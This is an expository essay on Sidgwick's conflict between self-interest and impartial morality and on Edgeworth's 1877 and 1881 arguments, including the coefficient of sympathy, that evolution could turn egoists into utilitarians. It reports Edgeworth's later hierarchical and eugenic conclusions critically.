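# Can Self-Interest Grow into Impartial Morality? Edgeworth's Evolutionary Argument and Its Critics

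## The conflict between self-interest and impartial morality

The conflict between self-interest and impartial morality is the problem of what a person ought to do when the act that is best for that person differs from the act that is best for everyone taken together. Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, gives a simple case. Bloggs promises his medicine to Jones, then falls ill himself. Without the medicine, Bloggs will have mild pain for a few months and then recover completely. Jones has a more severe form of the same illness and faces much worse pain over the same months. Jones has no way of hurting Bloggs for breaking the promise. Handing over the medicine would reduce the total amount of pain, but Bloggs would suffer less if he kept it.

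The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) gave the problem its standard form. In *The Methods of Ethics*, which he published in 1874 and revised until his death, Sidgwick (1907) held that it is reasonable to follow self-interest and also reasonable to follow impartial morality, and that he could find nothing to settle the matter between them. He called this the dualism of practical reason, where practical reason is the capacity to judge what one ought to do. F. Y. Edgeworth, a younger admirer who became a leading economist, replied in 1877 that an egoist who sees which way society is evolving has both the power and the motive to cultivate concern for everyone's happiness.

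### Two kinds of egoism, and utilitarianism

Psychological egoism is the claim that people in fact ultimately pursue only their own good. Rational egoism is the claim that people have most reason to do whatever best serves their own good. Impartial utilitarianism is the view that one ought to produce the greatest total happiness, counting equal happiness equally no matter who has it.

Sidgwick measured both a person's good and the general good in happiness, by which he meant the surplus of pleasure over pain. He thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so animals count. He also saw no reason why the value of someone's happiness should depend on when they live, so people not yet born count too. Because he was concerned with total rather than average happiness, he held that a utilitarian should prefer a larger population that is slightly less happy per head if its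 total happiness is greater. He thought the distribution of happiness mattered only when two totals seemed equal, in which case the more equal distribution was better. Utilitarianism can therefore conflict with Bloggs's self-interest much more than it does over one bottle of medicine.

People often infer rational egoism from psychological egoism, but this is a mistake. A person can aim only at their own good and still pursue it badly, which leaves open whether they ought to do better. As Skelton notes, Sidgwick also held that a dictate of reason must be a rule one knows one could break. If everyone always pursued their own greatest happiness, there would be no point in saying that they ought to. In fact, people often fail to do so. Skelton borrows Immanuel Kant's example of someone with gout who feasts and drinks this evening, knowing that it will cause her worse pain later.

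A better argument for the step appeals to motivation. If people can be moved only by their own good, then any principle that requires more of them requires the impossible, and only an egoistic principle remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) collects the replies, one of which is that the supposition looks false. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others seems to be a counterexample. A psychological egoist can say that he did it to escape years of guilt, but there is no reason to think that this explains every such case, and the guilt itself may presuppose that he already wanted to do right for its own sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested egoistic explanations of this sort one at a time. His subjects helped more when they felt more empathy, and the high-empathy subjects helped no less when they were offered an easy escape from the unpleasant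 feeling or led to believe that nobody would find out if they didn't help.

The other replies would hold even if psychological egoism were true. We use principles to criticise conduct as well as to endorse it, and nobody thinks that an imprudent choice refutes prudence. The argument from motivation also counts against ethical egoism. An act may serve Bloggs's interest without his realising it. If he can aim only at what he believes to be good for him, he cannot aim at that act, so he could no more follow a principle that required it than one that required an unselfish act.

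Rational egoism also does not depend on psychological egoism. After closely reading the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, Sidgwick gave up the belief that everyone always seeks their own pleasure, but he still thought it reasonable for people to seek their own happiness.

### Why both principles seemed reasonable

Sidgwick began as a follower of John Stuart Mill. He was attracted to Mill's claims that each person seeks their own happiness and that each person ought to seek the general happiness, and he did not at first notice that the two conflict. Mill argued from the first to the second by saying that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of persons. Sidgwick answered that even if everyone in a group wants their own happiness, it is possible that none of them wants the happiness of all. He imagined putting a dilemma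 to Mill: either a sacrifice for the general happiness serves my own happiness or it does not, and if it does not, why should I make it?

Sidgwick found less help in Kant than he had hoped. He accepted Kant's principle that one should act only on a rule that one could will everyone to follow. But a rational egoist can accept it too, because he can say that anyone who has to choose between his own happiness and the general happiness should choose his own.

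Sidgwick decided that utilitarianism needed an intuition, a proposition that is self-evident on careful reflection. He argued that we form the idea of a person's good on the whole by comparing and adding the goods of different moments in a life. Within that whole, the mere fact that a good comes later is no reason to care about it less. This is the axiom of prudence. We form the idea of universal good in the same way, from the goods of all individuals. Within that larger whole, "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless there is reason to think that more good will come about in one case than in the other. Sidgwick also thought that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at a part of it. It follows that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller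 or we are less able to know it or bring it about. Sidgwick called this the maxim of benevolence. Combined with the premise that happiness is the only ultimate good, for which he argued separately, it yields utilitarianism. He said that he saw its truth as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic or geometry.

An egoist can decline to take up the larger point of view. Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is therefore concerned with the quality of our own existence in an important way that we are not concerned with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aims. In the medicine case, the months of agony that Jones escapes are months in Jones's life, and escaping them does not compensate Bloggs for the months that Bloggs loses. In an 1889 essay,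 which Skelton quotes, Sidgwick wrote that he found two convictions equally clear in his own mind. One was that he ought to give up his own happiness whenever others would gain more than he lost, and the other was that it would be irrational to give up any of it without eventual compensation.

Sidgwick did see a way to challenge the egoist. If a utilitarian has to explain why I should sacrifice my happiness for the greater happiness of another, then an egoist should have to explain why I should sacrifice a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. The egoist counts only his own pleasures but does not care when they come, and it is not obvious what justifies treating time and persons differently. Sidgwick did not pursue the point, on the ground that common sense does not require reasons for pursuing one's own interest.

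### Where the sanctions give out

This conflict would matter little in practice if breaking a promise always did the promise-breaker more harm than good. Bloggs would then have one sensible choice, whichever principle he held. So Sidgwick examined what might make it in a person's interest to act morally. He took the word *sanction* from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of the utilitarian school. A sanction is a pleasure or pain, such as punishment, praise or guilt, that follows from conduct and gives a self-interested motive for or against it.

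In a tolerably ordered society, legal sanctions, the penalties the state inflicts, make serious open crime against a person's interest. They work less well on secret crime, where the chance of discovery may be so slight that the nearly certain gain outweighs the risk, and some flagrantly antisocial conduct escapes the law altogether. In times of disorder, a cool and skilful person may also gain wealth and power that would never have been available in peace.

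Social sanctions are other people's goodwill and the services it brings, or their distrust and dislike. Sidgwick took seriously the utilitarian argument from reciprocity: people pay more for the work of someone reliable, return kindnesses, and copy good behaviour when they see it. He agreed that a sensible egoist will for these reasons keep his engagements, work hard, hold his temper and do favours that take him little effort. But these rewards depend on appearing useful, so reciprocity gives no motive to refrain from secret harm. It also gives a much weaker motive to be good to the poor than to the rich and powerful, unless somebody who can retaliate sympathises with the poor. Nor is opinion uniform. Sidgwick pointed to trades and professions whose laxer codes tolerated, for example, bribery among politicians in certain ages or fraud among tradesmen. A person in such a group who keeps to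 the stricter public rule may gain only a reputation for eccentricity.

That leaves the internal sanctions, which are the satisfaction of a good conscience and the pain of a bad one. Sidgwick considered a soldier whose duty is to face a certain and painful death, and who could avoid it with little or no damage to his reputation. Dying would be in the soldier's interest only if remorse would make the rest of his life not worth having. Sidgwick saw no sign that most people's moral feelings are that strong. He also considered Plato's argument that the virtuous are happier because reason keeps their passions in order. He was willing to grant that order is better than chaos, but an egoist can be perfectly orderly by controlling all his impulses, including the kindly ones, so that none of them ever makes him lose more than he gains.

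In his last chapter Sidgwick turned to sympathy, which some utilitarians relied on entirely to reconcile self-interest with duty. He argued that selfish people tire of their own pleasures and miss the steadier satisfactions of caring about something larger, and he wrote that there is "no imprudence more flagrant than that of Selfishness". Most of us would be happier with more sympathy. Even so, sympathy does not always make a great sacrifice worthwhile. A man may have one or two people so dear to him that a life saved at the cost of their happiness would be worthless to him. Sidgwick doubted that many men, thinking it over coolly, would say even that, and the people for whom duty asks the sacrifice may be strangers. Strong affection can even work against duty, when the general good requires a loss to one's own family. And the more sympathetic people are, the more pain they will feel if they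 spend their lives among suffering they can only partly relieve.

Sidgwick based all this on observation of his own society and his own mind, without measurements. But a single good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that duty and interest *always* coincide. He thought they largely overlapped. He could also imagine the overlap becoming complete in a society where everyone agreed about morality and the law caught and punished every offence, or in one where everyone's moral feelings had grown far stronger, but actual societies fall short of both.

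### The missing premise and the two endings

The gap between self-interest and duty would close entirely if a just and all-powerful being rewarded everyone who promoted the general happiness and punished everyone who did not. Sidgwick noted that this moral order of the universe need not involve a personal God, since Buddhists attribute it to an impersonal law. He looked among his clearest moral intuitions for any assurance that such an order exists, and found none. He certainly wanted it to exist, but wanting it was no evidence that it did. Kant had suggested regarding one's duties as divine commands without claiming to know that there is a God. Sidgwick could not imagine doing so except in a moment of half-deliberate irrationality. In 1882 he helped to found the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated mediums and telepathy, and Skelton reports that he hoped to find signs of a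 life after death in which duty and interest might finally coincide. He did not believe that he had found any.

Sidgwick ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) in something close to despair. He wrote that without a belief in a perfect moral order, the whole system of our beliefs about reasonable conduct must fall. The "Cosmos of Duty" becomes a chaos, and the long attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound for "inevitable failure" from the start. Critics objected strongly, and in the preface to the second edition (1877) he said that he had yielded to them as far as he could by changing the opening of the final chapter and cutting most of its last paragraph.

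The 1907 text, which Sidgwick's colleague E. E. Constance Jones saw through the press after his death, is calmer. Sidgwick says that if we gave up hope of a moral order, it would not be reasonable to abandon morality, but we would have to abandon the idea of making it completely rational. In ordinary cases, where duty and interest agree, reason would still move us to do our duty. In the rare cases of conflict, reason would be "divided against itself" and would stop motivating us either way, so our stronger non-rational impulses would decide. He ends by asking whether we may legitimately believe in a moral order simply because our ethical beliefs would be inconsistent without it. He says that if natural science turns out to rest on assumptions we accept for no better reason, it will be hard to rule out such an assumption in ethics.

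The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) judges that the later endings are less bleak but the same in substance. This is right about the contradiction, which appears in both texts, as does the suspicion that the conflicting intuitions may be illusions. But the later editions also strengthened the egoist's side of the argument by adding the passage about the distinction between individuals. According to Skelton, Sidgwick first made the point in 1889, in reply to a complaint that he had never properly justified egoism, and put it into the fourth edition the following year.

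### How good the case for egoism is

Skelton criticizes that argument in a recent book. If the passage about separate individuals is meant as a proof, Skelton says, it fails for two reasons. First, it moves from a fact (you and I are different people) to a claim about what each of us ought to care about, and Sidgwick himself rejected that kind of inference. Second, it would justify at most some *extra* concern for oneself, whereas rational egoism requires exclusive concern. The philosopher David Brink instead reads the passage as an appeal to the principle that a sacrifice is rational only if the person making it is compensated. Skelton replies that this principle presupposes separate individuals and cannot be derived from their separateness, so it still lacks an argument.

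He therefore rebuilds the case from the axiom of prudence. One ought to aim at one's own good on the whole, and happiness is the only ultimate good, so one ought to aim at one's own happiness on the whole. The argument parallels Sidgwick's argument for utilitarianism, and Skelton finds the conclusion plausible. But rational egoism says that one ought to aim *only* at one's own happiness, and the support Sidgwick cites does not go that far. Common sense, Butler and Bentham all accept that we ought to look after our own happiness, but Butler adds that we must do so within the limits set by our other duties.

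Skelton's most awkward point for Sidgwick is that a nationalist could use Sidgwick's own argument, although Sidgwick thought it immoral to hold that a state may treat its own interest as paramount. The nationalist could say, in Sidgwick's words, that the distinction between one nation and another is real and fundamental, and ask for proof that it should not determine what a nation aims at. A defender of Sidgwick might answer that a nation has no feelings apart from those of its members, while Bloggs has a single consciousness that contains all his gains and losses. That difference is real, but it is only another fact, and somebody still has to explain why it should matter so much.

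Skelton concludes that Sidgwick should not have ended with the dualism. At best, Sidgwick had good support for both prudence and benevolence, and had found no strict order of priority between them. On this view, Bloggs no longer faces two complete and contradictory theories of what he ought to do, but his choice is still hard because he has to weigh his own pain against Jones's worse pain without a rule.

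### Three kinds of reconciliation

What would count as an answer to Sidgwick depends on which of three things one is trying to bring together.

A *coincidence of conduct* is a reconciliation of self-interest and morality in which the act that best serves the agent is also the morally right act. Suppose that Bloggs, a shopkeeper in a small town, has promised someone else medicine that would relieve his own pain. If he broke the promise, he would lose customers, which would be worse for him than the pain. He therefore hands over the medicine purely out of self-interest.

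In a *change of motive*, the agent comes to want others' happiness for its own sake. For example, Bloggs visits Jones every day for a week, sees what the illness is doing to him, and finds that he wants Jones to have the medicine more than he wants it for himself.

An *agreement of reasons* reconciles two principles by showing that one has authority and that the other either lacks it or follows from the first. Sidgwick described how this might work. Suppose Bloggs says that he should keep the medicine because his relief is good from the point of view of the universe, not merely good for him. Then Jones's greater relief is a greater good, and Bloggs's own premise favours giving the medicine to Jones. If Bloggs says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, this argument does not apply. Critics who try to discredit egoism by pointing to its evolutionary origins also want an agreement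 of reasons.

Succeeding in one of these does not guarantee succeeding in another, as Sidgwick saw. He wrote that showing an egoist that honesty pays has no tendency to make him accept the general happiness as his ultimate end. The egoist will accept it only as a means to his own happiness. Changing people's motives does not guarantee that helping pays, either, because sympathy can produce an impulse to help that is out of all proportion to the pleasure helping brings. Even if people became so sympathetic that they were never tempted to put themselves first, that would not show that such sympathy was in their interest. And Bloggs might agree with every step of the argument about the universe and still keep the bottle.

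But the three are not entirely independent. Sidgwick doubted that a man could wholly change his motives while he still believed that his own interest was the reasonable end of his actions. Such a man might resolve to devote himself to virtue and build up strong habits of it. But when virtue required an extreme sacrifice, he would notice, and he could always reconsider.

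## Edgeworth's argument, step by step

Edgeworth came to the problem through a dispute between Sidgwick and Alfred Barratt (1844–1881), an Oxford fellow and barrister who thought Sidgwick had treated egoism unfairly. Edgeworth wanted to answer Barratt but also borrowed from him.

### Barratt's case for egoism

Barratt published *Physical Ethics* in 1869, when he was twenty-four. He wanted ethics to become a branch of physics and psychology, and he thought physiology showed that every organism tends towards whatever brings it pleasure. Cohen, in *Economics and Ethics meet under the same umbrella*, describes this as psychological egoism, which Barratt believed must lead to ethical egoism and nothing more. Barratt rejected utilitarianism because he could find no scientific account of it.

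In 1877 Barratt turned these views against *The Methods of Ethics* in "The 'Suppression' of Egoism", an article for the new journal *Mind*. Uemiya (2007) sets out his complaints in *F.Y. Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics and His Utilitarianism*. Barratt said that Sidgwick's several "methods" were really one method with several results, because in each case Sidgwick consulted his own intuitions, and one person's intuitions show only what that person takes to be his duty. Barratt compared ethics to the study of sound. Nobody can tell by ear alone whether a note is the same for everyone who hears it, but the vibration of the air settles the question. He thought pleasure could do the same for ethics, since he took pleasure to come from physical stimuli that preserve the sense organs and pain from stimuli that damage them. He complained that Sidgwick had left out this physical proof and had also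 failed to answer an introspective one. According to the second proof, anyone who looks into his own mind will find that pleasure and pain are his only motives for voluntary action, and that each moves him in proportion to its strength.

Barratt accepted that people care about the general happiness. Any act, he said, affects both the agent and the agent's group, so there is one principle for the agent's own pleasure and another for the group's. In the simplest groups only egoism exists. As a group becomes more complex, its members have to live in harmony with the people around them, and they give more weight to the whole because praise, blame and the like change what their acts will bring them. So if Bloggs hands over the medicine because he dreads what the town would say, he is still an egoist, living in a complex society. Barratt concluded that utilitarianism had developed late, out of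 egoism, and that any ethical value it had came from its being a form of egoism.

Sidgwick replied in the same volume of *Mind* with *Mr. Barratt on "The Suppression of Egoism"* (1877). He said Barratt had overlooked that Sidgwick was reviewing the methods from a neutral position. According to Uemiya, he said of the physical method only that it was impossible, because an ethical conclusion requires an ethical premise. He then restated his view that, as Butler held, human life has two primary principles, reasonable self-love and conscience. He took the central rule of conscience to be in effect his maxim of benevolence, which forbids putting oneself before someone who stands to gain more. Barratt had objected that anyone who accepts this rule has confuted rational egoism. Sidgwick answered that he had contradicted egoism but not confuted it.

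A claim contradicts a principle if the two cannot both be true, and confutes it if it gives a reason to think the principle false. Two witnesses who tell incompatible stories contradict each other, but the contradiction alone does not show which of them is wrong. Sidgwick thought that conscience and self-love contradict each other in this way, without either confuting the other.

Sidgwick's reply refutes Barratt's physical proof, which is another attempt to infer rational egoism from psychological egoism. But Uemiya finds no explicit answer from Sidgwick to Barratt's account of how concern for the whole grows out of self-interest as societies become more complex. Edgeworth had already taken up that account when Barratt's death ended the dispute in 1881.

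### The argument of 1877

Edgeworth was thirty-two in 1877. He had taken a first in classics at Oxford and was living in London on a modest private income, studying mathematics, law and philosophy. He knew almost no economics. His first book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics*, compares the two antagonists, and its subtitle names the main work of each. He had worked from the first edition of Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, so he set out to answer the ending that foretold "inevitable failure".

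Edgeworth agreed with Sidgwick that the end of right action is the greatest total happiness, and with Barratt that ethics needs physiology. *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being* (Yee, 2024) quotes his reply to the worry that science would damage morality, which was that morality "might be no more injured by physical science than music by acoustics". His argument about egoism and utilitarianism occupies pages 14 to 33 and has five steps, some available in quotation and others only in paraphrase.

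1. *Sympathy has a physical basis, which people partly inherit.* Edgeworth wrote that physiology could discover "the cerebral cause of non-hedonistic action" that aims at the pleasure of others. The sentence stands on page 14, and Baccini (2025) quotes it in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*. The claim about inheritance comes from the theory of the nervous system in the preceding pages.
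2. *A person's greatest pleasure could lie in the pleasures of others.* This is nearly in Edgeworth's own words. He called it "not inconceivable" that this should always be so in the "calm moods which give the character to one's life".
3. *A few advanced people already desire universal happiness, and the desire is spreading.* The statement about the few is Baccini's paraphrase of page 33, apart from two Greek words, one for clever people and one for the morally serious. That the desire is spreading is an inference from Edgeworth's reference, in his conclusion, to the progress of evolution.
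4. *An egoist may therefore have "the power and the motive to cultivate a desire for the general good".* The quoted words are Edgeworth's.
5. *Over generations the result comes ever closer to pure utilitarianism without reaching it.* Edgeworth's phrase is "asymptotically approaching it", after a term that mathematicians use for a curve that draws ever nearer to a line and never touches it.

In Baccini's paraphrase, the egoist gets a powerful motive from *recognising* the direction in which society is evolving. Edgeworth's own sentences don't include this link. In the one Cohen quotes, Edgeworth says only that the egoist may have the motive.

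The theory of the nervous system allowed Edgeworth to concede a good deal to Barratt. He wrote that "all human actions take their rise in pleasure", but the pleasure need not be the agent's own. The nervous system connects present sensations with past pleasures and pains, both those the person has felt and those of earlier generations, which shaped the brain he inherited. Edgeworth took the idea of inherited connections from Herbert Spencer, the philosopher of evolution. If a man runs to pick up a stranger's fallen child with no thought of any pleasure for himself, then on this theory the impulse began in pleasures his ancestors felt, but its aim is the child's comfort. Edgeworth could therefore accept that all action starts in pleasure without accepting that all action aims at the agent's own pleasure, which Barratt needed to show and his evidence did not support.

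That is a real gain, although nobody had yet found the cause of sympathy in the brain, as Edgeworth said science could. The theory also does better at explaining why people have some sympathy than how a person could acquire more. If the strength of my sympathy depends on my ancestors, I have little power over it. The "power" in Edgeworth's conclusion has to come from the other store, the connections that people form during their own lives. His theory allows for these but doesn't specify how much they can strengthen sympathy.

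On page 16 Edgeworth added that, among all the impulses that do not aim at one's own pleasure, only the impulse towards the happiness of others is rational. This excludes some rivals to utilitarianism, such as keeping promises purely for the sake of keeping them, even when that makes everyone concerned worse off. But it does not exclude self-interest, which does aim at one's own pleasure, so two rational aims remain, as they did for Sidgwick. Edgeworth was therefore proposing that the egoist change his motive, with his own pleasure as the inducement, rather than arguing that egoistic and utilitarian reasons agree.

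Edgeworth hedges this step. He says it is "not inconceivable" that my greatest pleasure should lie in other people's, and so I "may" have a motive to cultivate a desire for it. Since the premise is only possible, so is the conclusion. Uemiya judges that the passage expresses Edgeworth's hope more than it explains how to resolve the dualism. Still, the possibility counts somewhat against Barratt, who thought that concern for the whole could never be more than egoism in another form. A coherent description of an egoist who comes to want the general good is a reason to doubt that. The possibility counts much less against Sidgwick, who had already said that he could imagine duty and interest coinciding in a society whose members had much stronger moral feelings. Edgeworth added the claim that actual society is moving that way and that an egoist alive now has reason to move with it. We have fewer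 of his own words for this part of the argument than for any other.

If the advanced few already take their deepest pleasure in the happiness of others, then a human brain is capable of it, and perhaps mine is too. Their example helps show that I have the power to change in this way, but it does not establish that I have a motive to. That depends on whether such people are happier than they would otherwise have been.

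It is also unclear who "the egoist" is, since he has one life and the approach to utilitarianism takes generations. If he cultivates a little sympathy and his great-grandchildren become nearly impartial, most of the change happens after his death, and an egoist has no stake in it. Edgeworth needs each generation to find that the next small step benefits it within its own lifetime. Otherwise his sentence describes how a population changes without giving anyone in it a reason to take the next step.

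Barratt had already argued that people give more weight to the whole as society develops. But he thought this process produces egoists who serve the group because doing so benefits them, while Edgeworth thought it produces people who want the general good. Cohen objects to reading Sidgwick and Barratt as equal influences on Edgeworth. The argument supports this objection, because Edgeworth used Barratt's science to explain how people change, but took the ideal they move towards from Sidgwick.

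### The coefficient of sympathy

Four years later Edgeworth returned to the subject with the economics he had learned from William Stanley Jevons, his neighbour in Hampstead. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he argued that Sidgwick's classification was incomplete. Between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian there may be any number of "impure methods", in which the happiness of others, compared with one's own, "counts for a fraction". He thought the actual person of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian".

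A footnote turns this into algebra. Two people, X and Y, are making a bargain. X's own happiness is P and Y's is Π. If X has some sympathy for Y, then what X tries to maximise is not P but

P + λΠ

where λ (lambda) is the "coefficient of effective sympathy", a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, X is a pure egoist. At λ = 1, he counts Y's happiness exactly as much as his own. Y does the same with a coefficient of his own. To return to the medicine, suppose that Bloggs would lose 10 units of happiness by handing it over and that Jones would gain 30. Bloggs hands it over if 30λ is greater than 10, so any coefficient above one third is enough.

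Edgeworth specified that X maximises this sum "in a calm, effective moment" to guard against a common misunderstanding, which he found in Spencer. Spencer had pointed to the good that self-indulgent people do, such as the man who has smiles and jokes for his wife because he is not always thinking of his duty. Edgeworth replied that an intelligent utilitarian will relax too, and that nobody ever meant he should keep an eye on the general good while kissing his wife. The test is whether he would deliberately sacrifice his own greatest happiness to that of others when he has collected himself and sees the alternatives clearly. So λ measures how much of his own happiness a person would give up for that of others on reflection, not how often he thinks of them.

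The formula therefore differs from the 1877 argument. In 1877 the egoist was to find his greatest pleasure in contemplating the pleasures of others, so serving them would also serve himself. In 1881 P is X's *own* happiness, and an X who maximises P + λΠ will sometimes choose to be less happy. If Bloggs enjoys seeing Jones recover, that enjoyment is already part of P, and λ measures what he would give up beyond it. The formula describes an egoist who has already cultivated a desire for the good of others, but it gives him no reason to start cultivating one.

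In the footnote, Edgeworth wanted to find out how sympathy affects bargaining. He called an agreement a settlement if the parties will not change it by mutual consent, because any change that helps one of them harms the other. Two isolated bargainers usually have many possible settlements, which together form what he called the contract-curve. He held that sympathy shortens this curve.

Edgeworth gave no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the argument. X and Y must divide one unit of a good, and they get nothing unless they agree. Each person's happiness is the logarithm of his share, so every doubling of a share adds the same amount of happiness. (Gustav Fechner, a German pioneer of experimental psychology, had proposed a law of this form for sensation, and Edgeworth based the mathematics of his 1877 book on a generalised version of it.) X wants the share x that maximises ln x + λ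 ln(1 − x). As x grows, the first term rises at the rate 1/x and the second falls at the rate λ/(1 − x). X stops wanting more when the two rates are equal, at x = 1/(1 + λ). If Y has the same coefficient, he wants the same share for himself, which would leave X with λ/(1 + λ). Every split between these two points is a settlement, because a move in either direction would displease one of them. Outside this range, both want to move back towards it. At λ = 0.5, for example, if X held four fifths of the good, he would prefer to give some up until he had two thirds.

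| λ | Share that each party may end up with | Gain to the other for which one would give up a unit of one's own happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | no gain is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.91 | more than 10 units |
| 0.5 | 1/3 to 2/3 | more than 2 units |
| 0.9 | 0.47 to 0.53 | more than 1.11 units |
| 1 | exactly 1/2 | more than 1 unit |

The last row is the utilitarian split, which gives the largest possible total of happiness. The narrowing occurs whenever each person's happiness rises more and more slowly as his share grows, not only when happiness is logarithmic. Any settlement then maximises some weighted sum of P and Π. When both parties are selfish, the weights can be in any ratio. When both have a coefficient λ, the weight on Π must be between λ and 1/λ times the weight on P. As λ rises towards 1, both limits approach 1, so the weights approach equality and the sum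 approaches the utilitarian total.

Edgeworth thought that even people with no sympathy might arrive at the utilitarian split. He agreed that Sidgwick had dispelled the illusion that the interest of all is the interest of each, and he looked for "a more earthy passage" from self-interest to at least the practice of utilitarianism. Suppose that two selfish bargainers reach a deadlock. Each sees that he cannot have his way and that one settlement is about as likely as another. They could more or less toss a coin, but both might prefer the certainty of a particular settlement, and the utilitarian one has features that make it stand out. Edgeworth concluded that the greatest total happiness is the natural basis for arbitration between self-interested parties.

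This coincidence of conduct is ingenious, but it covers only people who need each other's consent. If X already owned four fifths of the good and could walk away with it, he would have no reason to accept half. Bloggs is in the same position, because he has the bottle and Jones cannot hurt him.

Uemiya reads *Mathematical Psychics* as Edgeworth's second attempt to resolve the dualism, this time through contract and sympathy rather than evolution, which he had appealed to in 1877. This is true of the argument about arbitration. But in an appendix Edgeworth says that the gradual reconciliation of egoism and altruism, which he says Spencer describes beautifully, amounts to "the transformation of mixed into pure utilitarianism". In the footnote's terms, evolution still raises λ towards 1.

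### What an incomplete approach leaves

Edgeworth did not say how fast λ rises or how high it has risen, though its size makes a large difference to how an agent acts. Suppose an agent divides a good between herself and 1,000 other people, everyone's happiness is again the logarithm of their share, and she gives each of the others a coefficient λ of 0.1. She will keep ten times what each other person gets, because the ratio is 1/λ however many people there are.

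Yet in total she is generous. She keeps just under 1 per cent of the good and gives away the rest. Each of the others gets 0.0990 per cent, compared with 0.0999 per cent under an equal division, so her partiality makes almost no difference to them. In her calculation, their combined weight is 100 and her own is 1. Edgeworth had something like this in mind in 1877 when he pictured a soul that feels the pleasures of all other souls as a physical attraction (p. 28). The separate pulls add up to a force so strong that one could neglect every other motive.

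Her partiality matters more when the cost falls on her alone. Suppose Sidgwick's soldier would lose 50 units of happiness by dying and save his comrades 400 in total. A utilitarian would tell him to stay at his post. With a coefficient of 0.1, he counts the 400 as 40, and he runs. A coefficient above one eighth would have kept him there, but if his death would save his comrades only 60 units, he will run unless his coefficient is above five sixths. For any λ below 1, utilitarianism requires some sacrifices that the agent refuses.

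In the 1877 picture, the attraction did not vary "with the social distance". But in 1881 Edgeworth said that among real people the fraction doubtless diminishes as social distance grows. His mixed utilitarian therefore favours some people over others, as well as favouring himself. Suppose he gives a friend a coefficient of 0.5 and a stranger 0.05, and the three share a good on the same assumptions as before. He takes about 65 per cent, his friend gets 32 and the stranger gets 3. To become a pure utilitarian he would have to raise both coefficients to 1, which means a much larger increase for the stranger.

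Suppose, optimistically, that each generation closes half of the remaining gap. Starting from pure egoism, λ is 0.5 after one generation, 0.75 after two and about 0.999 after ten. By then the agent would keep a tenth of one per cent more than anyone else, which might be close enough for practical purposes, but Sidgwick had asked whether duty and interest *always* coincide, and no generation reaches a coefficient of 1. The question is most pressing for the early generations, whose coefficients are furthest from 1.

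### What Edgeworth meant by impartial

The equal split at λ = 1 depends on an assumption that Edgeworth did not accept, namely that both people get the same happiness from the same share. In his 1877 formula, as Baccini explains, a being's pleasure is

π = k (f(y) − f(β))

where y is the amount of stimulus that it receives, β is the smallest amount that gives any pleasure at all, and k is its capacity for pleasure. The function f rises more and more slowly, as a logarithm does. A being with a higher k gets more pleasure from the same stimulus and also gains more from each addition to it.

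If everyone has the same k and β, dividing the means of pleasure equally gives the greatest total. Otherwise, the greatest total comes from giving more to those with greater capacity. Suppose f is again a logarithm, X's capacity is 2 and Y's is 1. The total is then greatest when X has two thirds of the good and Y has one third, and two perfect utilitarians with λ = 1 would agree on that division. Edgeworth compared the problem to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy.

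This is still impartial in the sense that Sidgwick's principle requires, because a unit of happiness counts the same whoever has it. Sidgwick also knew that people differ in how much happiness they get from the same means. According to Uemiya, he thought the comparisons too obscure to act on and fell back on treating people alike. Edgeworth was willing to make them, and he did so by rank. In 1877 he held that a being's capacity for happiness depends on its place in the "order of evolution". He wrote that "sound utilitarianism" had never intended that Mr Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, should "count for one". He thought the same reasoning would justify a privileged class if Aristotle had been right that some human beings are slaves by nature.

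Edgeworth later went further in "The Hedonical Calculus", which he published in *Mind* in 1879 and reprinted in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. There he found a utilitarian basis for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He argued that society should not spread education evenly, since "in the general advance the most advanced should advance most". He also concluded that, in the abstract, people above a certain level of capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none. He qualified these views, holding that even unequal people should get equal shares in a famine and that it would be wrong to sacrifice the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty.

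His evidence for the ranking was very weak. He imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment, but no such instrument existed. He cited Barratt's remark that higher beings generally seem to have a higher capacity for pleasure. He admitted that some of his applications relied on supposed rather than ascertained differences. Part of his reasoning is also circular. He argued that utilitarianism is supported by its fit with the moral feelings of "many good men", but their feeling for aristocratic privilege fits only if the privileged are already assumed to have greater capacities. The rule would be disturbing even with perfect measurements, since it gives less to anyone whom illness or depression has left less able to enjoy things.

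Historians disagree about when the hierarchy entered Edgeworth's thought. The economist Peter Newman, in a 1987 essay that Baccini quotes and disputes, argued that Edgeworth began with a "happy utilitarian world" in which individuals merely happen to differ in their capacity for pleasure, and later changed it into something that owed more to social Darwinism and eugenics. Uemiya takes a similar view. He thinks that "evolution" meant social progress in the 1877 book and had come to include the ideas about heredity of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, only by 1881. Baccini replies that the hierarchy was there from the start. Once Edgeworth had made capacity variable and tied it to the order of evolution, he had a reason to treat people unequally before he had distributed anything, and the 1879 essay only made this plain.

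Baccini is right that the ranking was already in place in 1877, since the gorilla and the natural slaves both appear in that year's book. But Edgeworth drew milder conclusions there. He saw no reason to depart from equality between classes as close together as "the modern Aryan races". He observed that a hundred philosophers would enjoy more happiness than a hundred monkeys, but that the food for a hundred monkeys might not keep twenty philosophers alive, and he hoped that a "happy middle class" would inherit the earth. Baccini also says that Edgeworth attributed the differences to heredity in both works. Yet in a passage from 1877 that Baccini quotes, the cultivated man owes his advantage over the pauper to "his better education". By 1879 Edgeworth dismissed the suggestion that education produces differences in capacity. So his position did harden in those two years, as Newman thought.

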